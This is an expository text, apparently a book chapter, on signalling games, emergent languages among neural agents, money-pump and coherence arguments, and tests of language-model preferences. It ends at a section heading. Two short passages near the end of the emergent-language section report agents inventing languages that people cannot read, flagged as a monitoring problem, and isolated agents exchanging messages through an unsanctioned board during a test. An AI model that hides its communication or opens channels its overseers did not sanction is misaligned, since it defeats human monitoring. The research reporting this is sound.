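A signal can be more credible if it takes effort to send. In a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence, job candidates know their ability but employers do not. Suppose a job is worth 10 to any candidate, and the effort of getting a degree is equivalent to a loss of 6 for able candidates and 12 for others. If employers hire only graduates, an able candidate gains 4 by getting a degree, while anyone else would lose 2. Only able candidates get degrees, so employers can rely on a degree as a sign of ability, even if studying teaches nobody anything useful.

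Biologists apply similar reasoning to young animals that beg their parents for food. In John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, begging lowers every chick's fitness by the same amount, but food raises a hungry chick's fitness more than a well-fed one's. If food adds 10 to a hungry chick's fitness and 4 to a well-fed one's, and begging subtracts 5, only the hungry chick should beg.

This kind of honesty can leave every sender worse off. Suppose two-thirds of job candidates are able, and an employer gains as much from hiring an able candidate as it loses from hiring one who isn't. Without degrees, employers would hire everybody, and each candidate would get a payoff of 10. With degrees, employers benefit, but able candidates end up with 4 and the others with nothing.

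Costly signalling also has an empirical problem, because the costs observed in experiments and field studies are generally too low to keep signals fully honest, according to Huttegger and colleagues. They favour an alternative called a hybrid equilibrium, in which signals are less costly and only partly reliable.

Suppose a degree costs less able candidates 8 instead of 12, and only a third of all candidates are able. Full honesty is now impossible, since anyone would pay 8 for a job worth 10. In one equilibrium, all the able candidates and half of the others get degrees, and employers hire 80% of graduates and nobody else. Half of the graduates are able, so employers gain nothing on average by hiring more or fewer of them. For less able candidates, an 80% chance of a job worth 10 exactly covers the cost of 8. A degree therefore raises the probability that a candidate is able from one third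 to one half.

Under the replicator dynamics, hybrid equilibria are stable, and low mutation rates make them more stable. In simulations, a considerable share of starting points led to hybrid equilibria, while surprisingly few led to fully honest signalling. In Spence's game, the equilibrium in which nobody signals and receivers ignore signals is always stable, so agents won't necessarily come to use a suitable costly signal even when one exists.

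In small populations, signals may acquire meaning even if sending them doesn't lower the sender's payoff. Huttegger and colleagues describe a calculation for a game like that between a child who always wants food and a parent who wants to feed the child only when it is hungry, which is 40% of the time. Begging doesn't lower the child's payoff. In the only equilibria, the parent ignores the begging and never feeds the child. The child's average payoff is then 0.48, compared with 0.88 if it begs only when hungry and the parent believes it. It could get 1 by always begging and being believed.

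A large population would move from honesty to constant begging and then to disbelief. In a small population with rare mutations, each new strategy either takes over or dies out, and larger gains make a takeover more likely. Moving from disbelief to honesty gains the child and the parent 0.40 each, while moving from honesty to deceit gains the child only 0.12. The small population therefore spends 57% of its time communicating perfectly and only 19% in equilibrium. The time it spends communicating shrinks as the population grows.

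Signals can carry information even when senders and receivers have completely opposed interests. No informative equilibrium exists in that case, but under the replicator dynamics the two populations may keep adapting to each other chaotically without ever settling down, and the amount of information in their signals varies as they do.

In 2014, Huttegger and colleagues knew of no results on reinforcement learning in games with costly signals or conflicting interests. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) tested learners that adjust their strategies in small steps towards higher payoffs, in games with two states, two signals and two acts. The learners converged in games modelled on Spence's, but only partly in some other kinds of game. The Spence games had both an informative and an uninformative equilibrium, and reaching either counted as convergence, so two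 agents could converge without learning to signal.

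## What kinds of language do artificial agents develop?

The fishing crew's signalling game has only two or three states and a separate flag for each. Neural networks can play the same kind of game with thousands of photographs as states and strings of symbols as signals, which makes many more codes possible. The networks often learn to communicate, but their codes can differ from human languages in surprising ways.

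### A game between two networks

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained two networks with no shared weights to play a referential game, in which a sender has to identify a target for a receiver. Both networks receive the same two photographs, for example of a cat and a car. The sender's input also indicates which one is the target, and the sender sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver gets the symbol and the photographs, in random order, and picks a photograph. If it picks the target, both networks get a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. After a success, training makes the same symbol and the same choice more likely in similar situations.

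The photographs showed 463 kinds of object. After 50,000 training steps, the networks succeeded at least 99% of the time, but one design of sender used only two symbols. Two are enough because the sender sees both photographs and can compare them. For instance, one symbol could mean "the brighter picture" and the other "the darker picture", so the networks could succeed without a word for "cat".

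A sender built to compare the two photographs feature by feature used up to 58 symbols. Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each. About 46% of the objects belonged to the most common category in their group, such as mammals or weapons, compared with about 19% expected from random assignment. Symbols matched categories slightly better when the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kinds of object, such as two breeds of dog, because they could no longer rely on details of a particular picture.

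In *How Agents See Things* (2018), Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni found that networks trained on this game could also succeed with pictures of random noise. The networks had learned to tell any two pictures apart in a way that had little to do with what the pictures showed. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that the symbols stand for the concepts a person would use.

Other early experiments gave the networks more help during training. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared learning by trial and error with a method that uses the receiver's errors to correct the sender directly. In the second method, messages are ordinary numbers during training, so the training program can calculate how each number should change to reduce the receiver's error. After training, the program rounds each number to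 0 or 1.

In one task, two networks each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's digit after receiving four one-bit messages. The networks learned a binary code for the digits with the direct method, but not by trial and error. The researchers also had to add noise to the channel during training, which pushed the messages towards two clearly separate values. This suggests one reason why signals might become discrete.

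*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) studied agents in a simulated two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks. An agent might have the private goal of getting another agent to go to the green landmark. The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmark colours and each other, so a typical message amounted to "go to, green". They usually sent the symbol for the action first, because the listener could start moving before it knew the destination. If there was only one landmark, they developed no symbol for it.

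When Mordatch and Abbeel stopped the agents from using symbols, the agents pointed to a landmark by looking at it or led the other agent there. If the other agent also couldn't see them, they pushed it to the landmark. Pointing is communication in the sense used here, but pushing isn't.

### Why sending and listening obstruct each other

Passing corrections through the channel makes training much easier, but it treats the two agents almost as one network with a narrow middle. Learning is harder for separate agents that learn only from rewards because, as with the lookout and the crew, neither gains anything by using the signals until the other does.

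Foerster and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. The sender and the receiver each see a private coin toss, and the receiver has to say whether the coins match. Both players get a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Until they share a code, every message and every answer has an average reward of zero, so neither player has any reason to change.

Lucky successes can break such a tie, as they do for the urn players. But Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that the tie is stable in some tasks. If one action is clearly best without any information, the receiver should keep choosing it as long as the messages are nearly random. Training also often includes a bonus for varied behaviour to encourage exploration, which keeps the sender's messages close to random.

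One way to help agents learn to communicate is to build in two biases, rewarding the sender for sending different messages in different situations and the receiver for acting differently after different messages. Neither bias specifies what a message should mean, and most ways of satisfying them are useless for the task, but each makes one agent behave in a way the other can learn from.

They tested the biases in two games. In the first, each agent saw a handwritten digit and the receiver had to name the sum of the two digits. In the second, one agent could find treasure in a set of tunnels but couldn't reach it, and its partner could reach the treasure but had a much harder time finding it. Each figure is the share of 50 training runs that did better than agents could without communicating:

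| Bias added | Adding digits | Finding treasure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Sender only | 98% | 84% |
| Receiver only | 88% | 64% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

In the digit game, the order of events supported the explanation. Whichever agent had the bias, the other was the first to have something to gain from the channel. Rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver didn't help, because the best way to influence a given receiver doesn't depend on the sender's digit.

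The biases help agents begin to communicate, but only imperfectly. In a typical successful run of the treasure game, the first agent reported only whether there was treasure in the rightmost tunnel, and its partner had to search the other tunnels. This is similar to partial pooling in simple signalling games.

### Messages that nobody uses

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Ryan Lowe and colleagues divided communication into positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender observes or does, and positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. They trained agents on simple games with a message channel. In some cases they found positive signalling without positive listening, where an agent's messages reliably predicted its own next action but its partner ignored them.

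Messages can carry information by accident. A network often computes its message and its action from the same internal features, so training the action also shapes the message. Someone who studied only the messages might wrongly conclude that the agents were communicating.

Listening is also easy to misjudge. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures it by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it receives. Accurate predictions don't prove that the agent is listening, since the message and the action may both depend on something both agents can see. As with probes, intervening is a safer test. Eccles and colleagues replaced the messages in the treasure game with the symbol that most strongly indicated one particular tunnel. In the typical run, the partner then reached that tunnel after an average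 of 36 steps, compared with 101 when the messages were unchanged.

### Long words for common things

In every human language linguists have studied, frequent words tend to be shorter. The linguist George Zipf described this pattern, known as the law of abbreviation, and argued that it arises because it saves effort. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether networks would develop it too. A speaker had to identify one of 1,000 items to a listener in a message of up to 30 symbols. The most common item came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest.

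The networks did the opposite of what Zipf's law predicts. Nearly all their messages were close to the maximum length, and the most common items had the longest. The table gives average lengths, weighted by how often each message or word occurs, for an alphabet of 40 symbols. The English and Arabic figures are for the 1,000 most frequent words in each language.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
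| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |
| Arabic | 3.1 |
| English | 3.7 |
| Networks with a penalty for length | 7.2 |
| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Networks without a penalty | 29.4 |

The preference for long messages came from the listener. Untrained speakers produced messages no longer than random typing would. But when untrained listeners received messages from different codes, the trained networks' long messages produced the most distinct internal states, which makes them the easiest to tell apart. Training did not penalise extra symbols, so nothing counteracted this preference. Adding a small penalty for each symbol restored the law of abbreviation, although fewer training runs succeeded. With a large penalty, the networks failed to communicate at all.

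In some experiments with artificial languages, people similarly prefer longer words when these take no extra effort. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that later simulations also reproduced the law that common things get short words, by adding biases that imitate how people produce and understand speech. Short words for common things therefore appear when effort matters as well as clarity, not whenever communication succeeds.

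### Two codes for coloured shapes

A language is compositional if the meaning of a message is built from the meanings of its parts. Suppose a sender has to describe nine objects, each with one of three colours and one of three shapes, in messages of two letters. Here are two codes that both identify every object:

| | Circle | Square | Triangle | | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
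| | *Compositional* | | | | *Arbitrary* | | |
| Red | aa | ab | ac | | cb | aa | bc |
| Blue | ba | bb | bc | | ac | ca | cc |
| Green | ca | cb | cc | | ba | ab | bb |

In the compositional code, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. A listener who has learned every message except those for the red circle, the blue square and the green triangle can still work out what "aa", "bb" and "cc" mean. With the arbitrary code, the listener would have to guess which new message belongs to which object. The difference in how many associations the listener must learn grows quickly with the number of objects. For 100 colours and 100 shapes, a compositional code requires 200 associations and an arbitrary one requires 10,000.

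Researchers have often judged compositionality by eye or by labelling symbols by hand, a practice Keresztury and Bruni (2020) criticised in *Compositional properties of emergent languages in deep learning*. The usual numerical measure is topographic similarity, the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ. It is 1 for the compositional code above and −0.11 for the arbitrary one.

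Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, added a measure called positional disentanglement, which checks whether each position in a message is informative about only one attribute:

(1/L) × Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] ÷ H(sⱼ)

L is the length of the message and H(sⱼ) is the entropy of the symbol in position j. I(sⱼ; a₁) is how much that symbol reveals about the attribute it is most informative about, and I(sⱼ; a₂) is how much it reveals about the second most. The compositional code scores 1, while the arbitrary code scores 0 because each letter reveals as much about colour as about shape.

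### Generalisation without compositionality

Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2020 that agents don't need a compositional code to describe new combinations, such as a blue circle when they have seen only other blue things and other circles. Success at this task therefore doesn't show that their language is compositional.

The networks described objects with two to four attributes, each with between 4 and 100 possible values. They trained on nine tenths of the combinations and were tested on the rest. They did well on the new combinations if there were enough possible objects, but their success was almost unrelated to how compositional their codes were, with a significant correlation in only 4 of 141 settings. Among codes for 10,000 objects that worked on over 98% of new combinations, positional disentanglement, a measure of compositionality, ranged from 0.02 to 0.72.

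A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a language describes coloured shapes in two-letter words. The colours red, blue and green are numbered 0, 1 and 2, as are the shapes circle, square and triangle. The first letter stands for the colour's number plus the shape's, and the second for the colour's number plus twice the shape's. The letters a, b and c mean 0, 1 and 2, and the count returns to 0 after 2. A blue square is then "ca", since 1 + 1 is 2 and 1 + 2 returns to 0. Neither letter alone reveals anything about colour or shape, so positional disentanglement is 0, and topographic similarity is −1. Yet anyone who has worked out the rule can describe a new combination perfectly.

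The networks' codes were usually less tidy. In one, the third symbol alone identified the first attribute 89% of the time, and the second symbol alone identified the second attribute 68% of the time. The remaining symbol resolved the ambiguous cases for both. Similarly, context in human languages can show which sense of a word the speaker means.

Compositional codes still had advantages. Of the codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% worked on more than 80% of new combinations. The researchers also trained new receivers to understand existing senders. The more compositional a code was, the faster receivers of the original design learned it (a correlation of 0.87) and the better they understood new combinations (0.80). The correlations were weaker, at 0.35 and 0.50, for a receiver with a different architecture.

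Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, argue that even these advantages depend on the task. In their experiments with hand-built codes, some non-compositional codes were at least as easy to learn as compositional ones and generalised at least as well. For example, if a receiver only had to sort objects by the sum of their colour and shape numbers, a code based on sums would give the answer in its first letter, while the compositional code would require the receiver to read both letters and add them. A code is easy to use if its parts match what the receiver needs to know, which may not be the attributes a person would list.

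### What pushes a code towards structure

The number of available symbols is one influence on the language agents develop. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), one agent questions another to learn two of an object's three attributes (colour, shape and style). When each agent had 64 symbols, enough to name every object separately, they got both attributes right for 25.6% of new objects. When the answering agent had four symbols and no memory of earlier exchanges, the agents developed a compositional code and got both right for 74.4%. Both pairs of agents were perfect on objects they had seen in training.

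Too tight a limit on symbols or messages can also prevent agents from learning. In the 2020 experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues, when networks had many objects to describe, no run succeeded until there were on average about six times as many possible messages as objects, although a perfect compositional code would have needed only one message per object. Mordatch and Abbeel also found that a small vocabulary made agents confuse different concepts. They instead allowed 20 symbols and gave agents a lower reward for using rare ones. The penalty was about 0.7 for a symbol that made up half of all past use, compared with 4.6 for one that made up 1%. The agents used many symbols at first and then settled on a few, which they combined.

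The effect of population size is less clear. People in larger groups tend to develop more systematic artificial languages, but simulations with neural networks have often failed to show this. In *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* (2022), Mathieu Rita and colleagues suggested that this is because simulated populations usually consist of identical learners. When the researchers made some agents learn faster than others, larger populations did develop more stable and structured codes.

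Replacing learners has a more consistent effect. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019), Fushan Li and Michael Bowling periodically replaced the listener with an untrained one. A speaker whose code was easy to learn regained its rewards sooner, and the codes became more structured. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) applied the same idea to populations, periodically replacing some members.

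Conflicting interests make it harder for agents to develop any code. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019), adding the partner's reward to each agent's own greatly increased their success. Kris Cao and colleagues (*Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, 2018) found that selfish agents failed to use cheap talk when bargaining over items, while agents that shared their rewards succeeded. But Mikhail Noukhovitch and colleagues showed in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) that selfish agents can learn to communicate when their interests partly overlap, and that they communicate more as the overlap grows. This fits Crawford and Sobel's analysis of the biased sender.

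### Passing a language on

Human languages survive only if each new generation can learn them from a limited number of examples. Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith studied this process, called iterated learning, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory* (2008). They invented random words for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. A volunteer studied the words for about half of the pictures and then had to name all of them. Those answers became the language for the next person, and the chain continued through ten people.

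In the first experiment, the languages became easier to learn by losing words. In one language, a single word came to cover everything that moved horizontally. In a second experiment, the researchers removed duplicates from the words they passed on, so that each word a learner studied referred to only one picture. The languages then developed parts with their own meanings, such as a beginning that gave the colour and an ending that gave the movement. The volunteers were only trying to reproduce what they had learned, and nobody designed this structure.

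The two experiments show that compositionality required pressure for a language both to be learnable from part of its vocabulary and to distinguish different meanings. With only the first pressure, a language with very few words would be enough.

*Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) reproduces both pressures in networks. New agents first learn for a limited time from messages that the previous generation produced. They then play a referential game, which penalises ambiguous messages, and produce examples for the next generation. Agents learn compositional codes faster, so these codes survive the limited training better and become dominant over successive generations. The compositional codes also performed well on objects that the researchers had held back.

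The bottleneck differs between people and networks. A person who has seen only half of the words must invent the rest, probably using habits from a language they already know. A large network can memorise an arbitrary code if it trains for long enough, so the researchers have to cut its training short. In both cases, the structure comes from repeated learning by newcomers as well as from the need to communicate.

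### Agents that already share a language

Language models start with a shared language, unlike the players in Lewis's games, so researchers use them to study different questions. One is whether a group can settle on a convention without central control. Luc Steels began studying this in the 1990s with naming games, in which pairs of simulated agents try to agree on a word for something.

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli ran a naming game with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). In each round, two agents chose a name from a fixed list, and both gained if they chose the same one. Each agent had access only to its own recent rounds and had no information about the rest of the population. Each population still settled on a single name.

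Some names became the convention more often than others, even when agents tested individually showed no preference between them. Small differences in how agents responded to early successes and failures could add up over many rounds. A committed minority that always used another name could also overturn an established convention, although the size needed varied greatly between models. The agents created a convention but not a language, because the researchers supplied the names and wrote the rules of the game in plain English.

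More recent experiments give agents a reason to abandon ordinary language. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a referential game with models that can process images, so researchers can measure whether a message works even if they can't understand it. The results suggest that these models may invent words when their communication is tightly limited, and that explicit instructions can lead them to develop language variants more efficient than natural language.

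In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents respond to a simulated emergency. Each agent has different information, and messages use up a limited budget. Under the right conditions, including a chance to review each attempt afterwards, sufficiently capable models created new, non-English languages. These had rules for forming new words and sentences. New agents could learn the languages, and so could some models too weak to create one.

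The budget acts like the length penalty in the 2019 experiments, and the new agents are like the newcomers in iterated learning. The experiment shows that agents can move away from a language that people understand, which *GlossoGen* identifies as a problem for monitoring them. It doesn't show that the same structure would arise among agents that start without a language, because these models had already learned human languages.

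Agents may also find new channels for exchanging messages without changing their language. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and files through an unsanctioned message board during a test.

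## What other general properties should a capable agent have?

Theorists have also argued that we should expect capable agents to have consistent preferences, divide their work among modules, keep track of changing conditions and try to keep their options open.

### Paying to go round in circles

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who can have one of three contracts:

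| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank matters more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer. This is a money pump, a series of trades that exploits an agent's preferences to make it pay for something it could have kept for free.

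If she knows all the offers in advance, she can see that swapping C for B would lead her to pay for A again, so she stops at C. But Gustafsson shows that the dean can still get her to pay by changing the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let her keep A permanently for $20. If she refuses, he offers her B permanently, and if she refuses that too, she chooses between A and C. She knows she would pick C at the end, so she would accept B before that. Her first choice is therefore between B and paying $20 for A, and she pays.

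### What the coherence theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) checked the theorems that writers on AI safety have often cited as extending this result to all of an agent's preferences, and found that none of them does. Such a "coherence theorem" would show that an agent that doesn't act as though it maximises expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none.

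The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It states that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, where the options include gambles:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
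- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when the same chance of getting Z instead accompanies both.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem doesn't involve losses or exploitation. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps are arguments for the axioms, and they depend on further assumptions about how agents choose.

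Completeness is the easiest axiom to doubt. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent between them, you would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

Someone could try to exploit this gap. You start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. You have lost a dollar. Your preferences allowed each swap, but they didn't force you to make both. Thornley suggests avoiding the loss by never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. You would then keep the album, because you like the egg alone less than the egg and the dollar you gave up. This policy never requires you to act against a preference, as long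 as your strict preferences are transitive, you know which offers are coming and you can think ahead.

The policy makes your choice between the album and the egg depend on what you turned down earlier. Gustafsson argues that a rational choice depends only on the options that are still open, and he rejects attempts to escape money pumps by sticking to a plan. He may be right about rationality, but Thornley's argument seems stronger as a prediction about which agents will exist. An agent needs only some memory to follow the policy, and selection doesn't disfavour an agent that never loses anything. Selection also only weakly disfavours agents with exploitable preferences if nobody in their environment offers the trades that would exploit them.

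### An agent as a committee

Wentworth proposed a different type of agent in *Why Subagents?* (2019). His example is an agent that prefers to keep whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and won't trade one for the other. No utility function over toppings describes these preferences, but they fit a committee in which one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and each can veto a trade.

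Wentworth argues that such a committee, in which each member has its own utility function, can represent any preferences over finitely many outcomes, as long as they contain no cycles. His main example is financial markets, which are very hard to exploit. The trades a market accepts depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, so the market as a whole generally has no utility function. He only conjectures that the result extends to uncertain outcomes. The result describes only the agent's choices, so it doesn't show that the agent contains separate parts that negotiate.

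Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that committee members gain by striking a deal that gives the committee complete preferences. Their example uses two people with these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose that on half of all days John and David have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes every swap to anchovy and David vetoes every swap to pepperoni, so David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If both give up these vetoes, they have anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2. If the two offers aren't equally common, they can decide at random which vetoes to give up, with probabilities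 that make both better off. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. They acknowledge that their argument assumes both members expect the same offers and consider the future when they make the deal but ignore it when they trade.

In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. He agreed that this rule can lead to dominated strategies. But an agent that considered the whole series of offers could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, because it has no preference against either swap. It would end up with a pizza that both members like better, without first completing its preferences. So the case for utility maximisation depends on how agents with incomplete preferences make decisions, which the axioms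 don't specify.

### Testing the preferences of language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found signs of complete and transitive preferences in large language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were more decisive, and the probability of a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest.

Choices between fixed outcomes can't easily distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that an indifferent model with no bias towards the first option should give each option half the probability. But a model with a preferential gap could do the same. As with the egg and the dollar, we need to improve one of the options and see whether the model then prefers it.

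Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did something similar with outcomes from the 2025 study. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. Improving an outcome should never make a model less likely to choose it. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step series showed no drop in that likelihood. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time.

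| Model | No dips, reasoning off | No dips, reasoning on | Significant trend, reasoning off | Significant trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

The largest model was not the most coherent, and reasoning before answering improved the measured coherence of all three. However, the test fails a series for one small dip and passes a model that ignores the improvements altogether. Statistically significant trends were also less common with reasoning on, so part of the apparent gain may come from flatter responses. A preferential gap could explain a flat series or a small random dip, but not why a model would reliably choose an outcome and then reliably reject a better version of it.

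In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied cycles in the choices of seven open-weight models. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the inconsistencies were too large for any single ranking with independent random noise to explain.

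Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. For example, if a model picks at random between A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B for each question, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

This resembles a committee in which one randomly chosen member makes each decision. Such an agent can end up paying to return to an option it already had. The committees Wentworth described in 2019 avoid these cycles because all their members have to agree.

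The rankings needn't represent values, either. It took the equivalent of almost five rankings to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities has more people, even though there is only one correct order of cities by population. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture put almost all its weight on one ranking, so switching between rankings probably doesn't explain the inconsistencies in those cases.

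Even when a model's choices are consistent, they may be only weakly related to what it does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a utility function to the stated preferences of each of seven models, and these functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Blind judges compared entries written for outcomes the model had ranked high with entries written for those it had ranked low.

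| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could produce better work when asked, and they did worse when winning would fund something harmful, but how they ranked the outcomes made no clear difference to their work. They may not have treated the sponsor's promise as real. Still, a model's stable ranking of outcomes in a questionnaire isn't good evidence that it pursues the ones it ranks highly.

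### When modules evolve

An agent's preferences can be divided among the members of a committee, and its machinery can be divided into modules, which are parts with many internal connections and few connections to each other. The usual argument for modularity is that a modular system can change one part without disturbing the rest.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested this in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They simulated the evolution of small logic circuits with four input bits, x, y, z and w. One goal was to output 1 if x differed from y *and* z differed from w. The other replaced "and" with "or".

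When the goal stayed the same, evolution produced circuits that worked but had no clear modules. When the goal alternated every 20 generations, the circuits evolved one module that compared x with y, another that compared z with w, and a third that combined the results. After each change of goal, only the last module had to change, so populations adapted within a few generations. Kashtan and Alon found the same pattern in small neural networks that recognised shapes on the left and right of an artificial retina.

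Modules didn't evolve when the experiment switched between unrelated goals, and they tended to disappear once the goal stopped changing. The experiment therefore supports a narrower prediction, that modules should evolve when tasks keep recombining the same subproblems. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013) that modular networks also evolve under a fixed goal if every connection is penalised. Animals face a similar penalty because they have to grow and maintain their neural connections, but ordinary training of an artificial network doesn't impose one.

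Nayebi derives a different kind of modularity from his theorem on memory, which says that an agent with low regret must distinguish histories that call for opposite bets. Suppose the bets fall into separate blocks. For a robot in an office building, one block might concern whether the lift has power and another which floor the robot is on. Nayebi shows that the robot must make the relevant distinctions within every block. If block i makes up a share pᵢ of the bets and the average regret is δ̄, then the probability of drawing a pair of histories and a bet from that block for which the robot's memory wrongly treats the two histories alike is at most

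2δ̄ ÷ (pᵢ × c), where c = 4γ ÷ (1 + 2γ)

and γ is how far the event's probability must be from one half, in opposite directions, after the two histories. With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.01, the limit is 0.06 for a block that makes up half the bets, but 0.6 for one that makes up a twentieth. An agent can therefore do well on average while confusing a lot in a block that rarely comes up.

Nayebi calls this informational modularity, and it doesn't require the memory to have separate parts. If the building has three floors and the lift is either on or off, the robot can store both the floor and the lift's state as a single number from 1 to 6. This number preserves every distinction the result requires, but no separate part of it represents the lift. Similarly, the taxi network that learned Manhattan from random walks represents thousands of intersections in one small, shared part of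 its activations. Kashtan and Alon measured how a circuit's components connect, whereas Nayebi's result concerns only which situations lead to different memory states.

### Keeping track of the regime

Conditions can change in ways that an agent's latest observation doesn't reveal. Suppose cleaners sometimes wax the corridor floor, so that a robot's moves succeed with probability 0.3 instead of 0.9. The floor looks the same either way, but the robot can tell whether it has been waxed from how often it has slipped recently. Nayebi calls hidden conditions like this "regimes".

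If we ask the robot to bet on whether its next move will succeed, it should bet yes on a dry floor and no on a waxed one. Suppose the two regimes are equally common and the robot's recent moves make it almost certain which one it is in. If it doesn't tell them apart, its best strategy is to always bet yes, which gives an average regret of about 0.29. A corollary of the theorem on memory implies that a robot with a lower average regret must have a memory that reflects the regime.

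Nayebi compares internal variables that track regimes with the states studied in affective neuroscience, such as moods or the drives that keep the body in balance. These states influence behaviour, attention and learning across many tasks at once. He describes the comparison as a claim about functional organisation, not about feelings or any particular theory of emotion.

Even as a claim about function, the comparison with mood goes well beyond the corollary. The corollary requires only that the agent's memory differs between regimes when the right bet differs. It doesn't show that one variable records the regime, that this variable influences many kinds of behaviour, or that any state is good or bad for the agent. Keeping track of a regime isn't enough for a mood, since a heating controller with summer and winter settings does that too.

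Some trained networks do more than the corollary requires. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on choices whose payoffs were stable at some times and changed often at others. They then froze its weights, so it could adapt only through its activations. It still responded more strongly to recent outcomes when payoffs changed often. A state that affects how fast an agent learns is closer to what Nayebi has in mind, although this network faced only one kind of task.

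### Keeping options open

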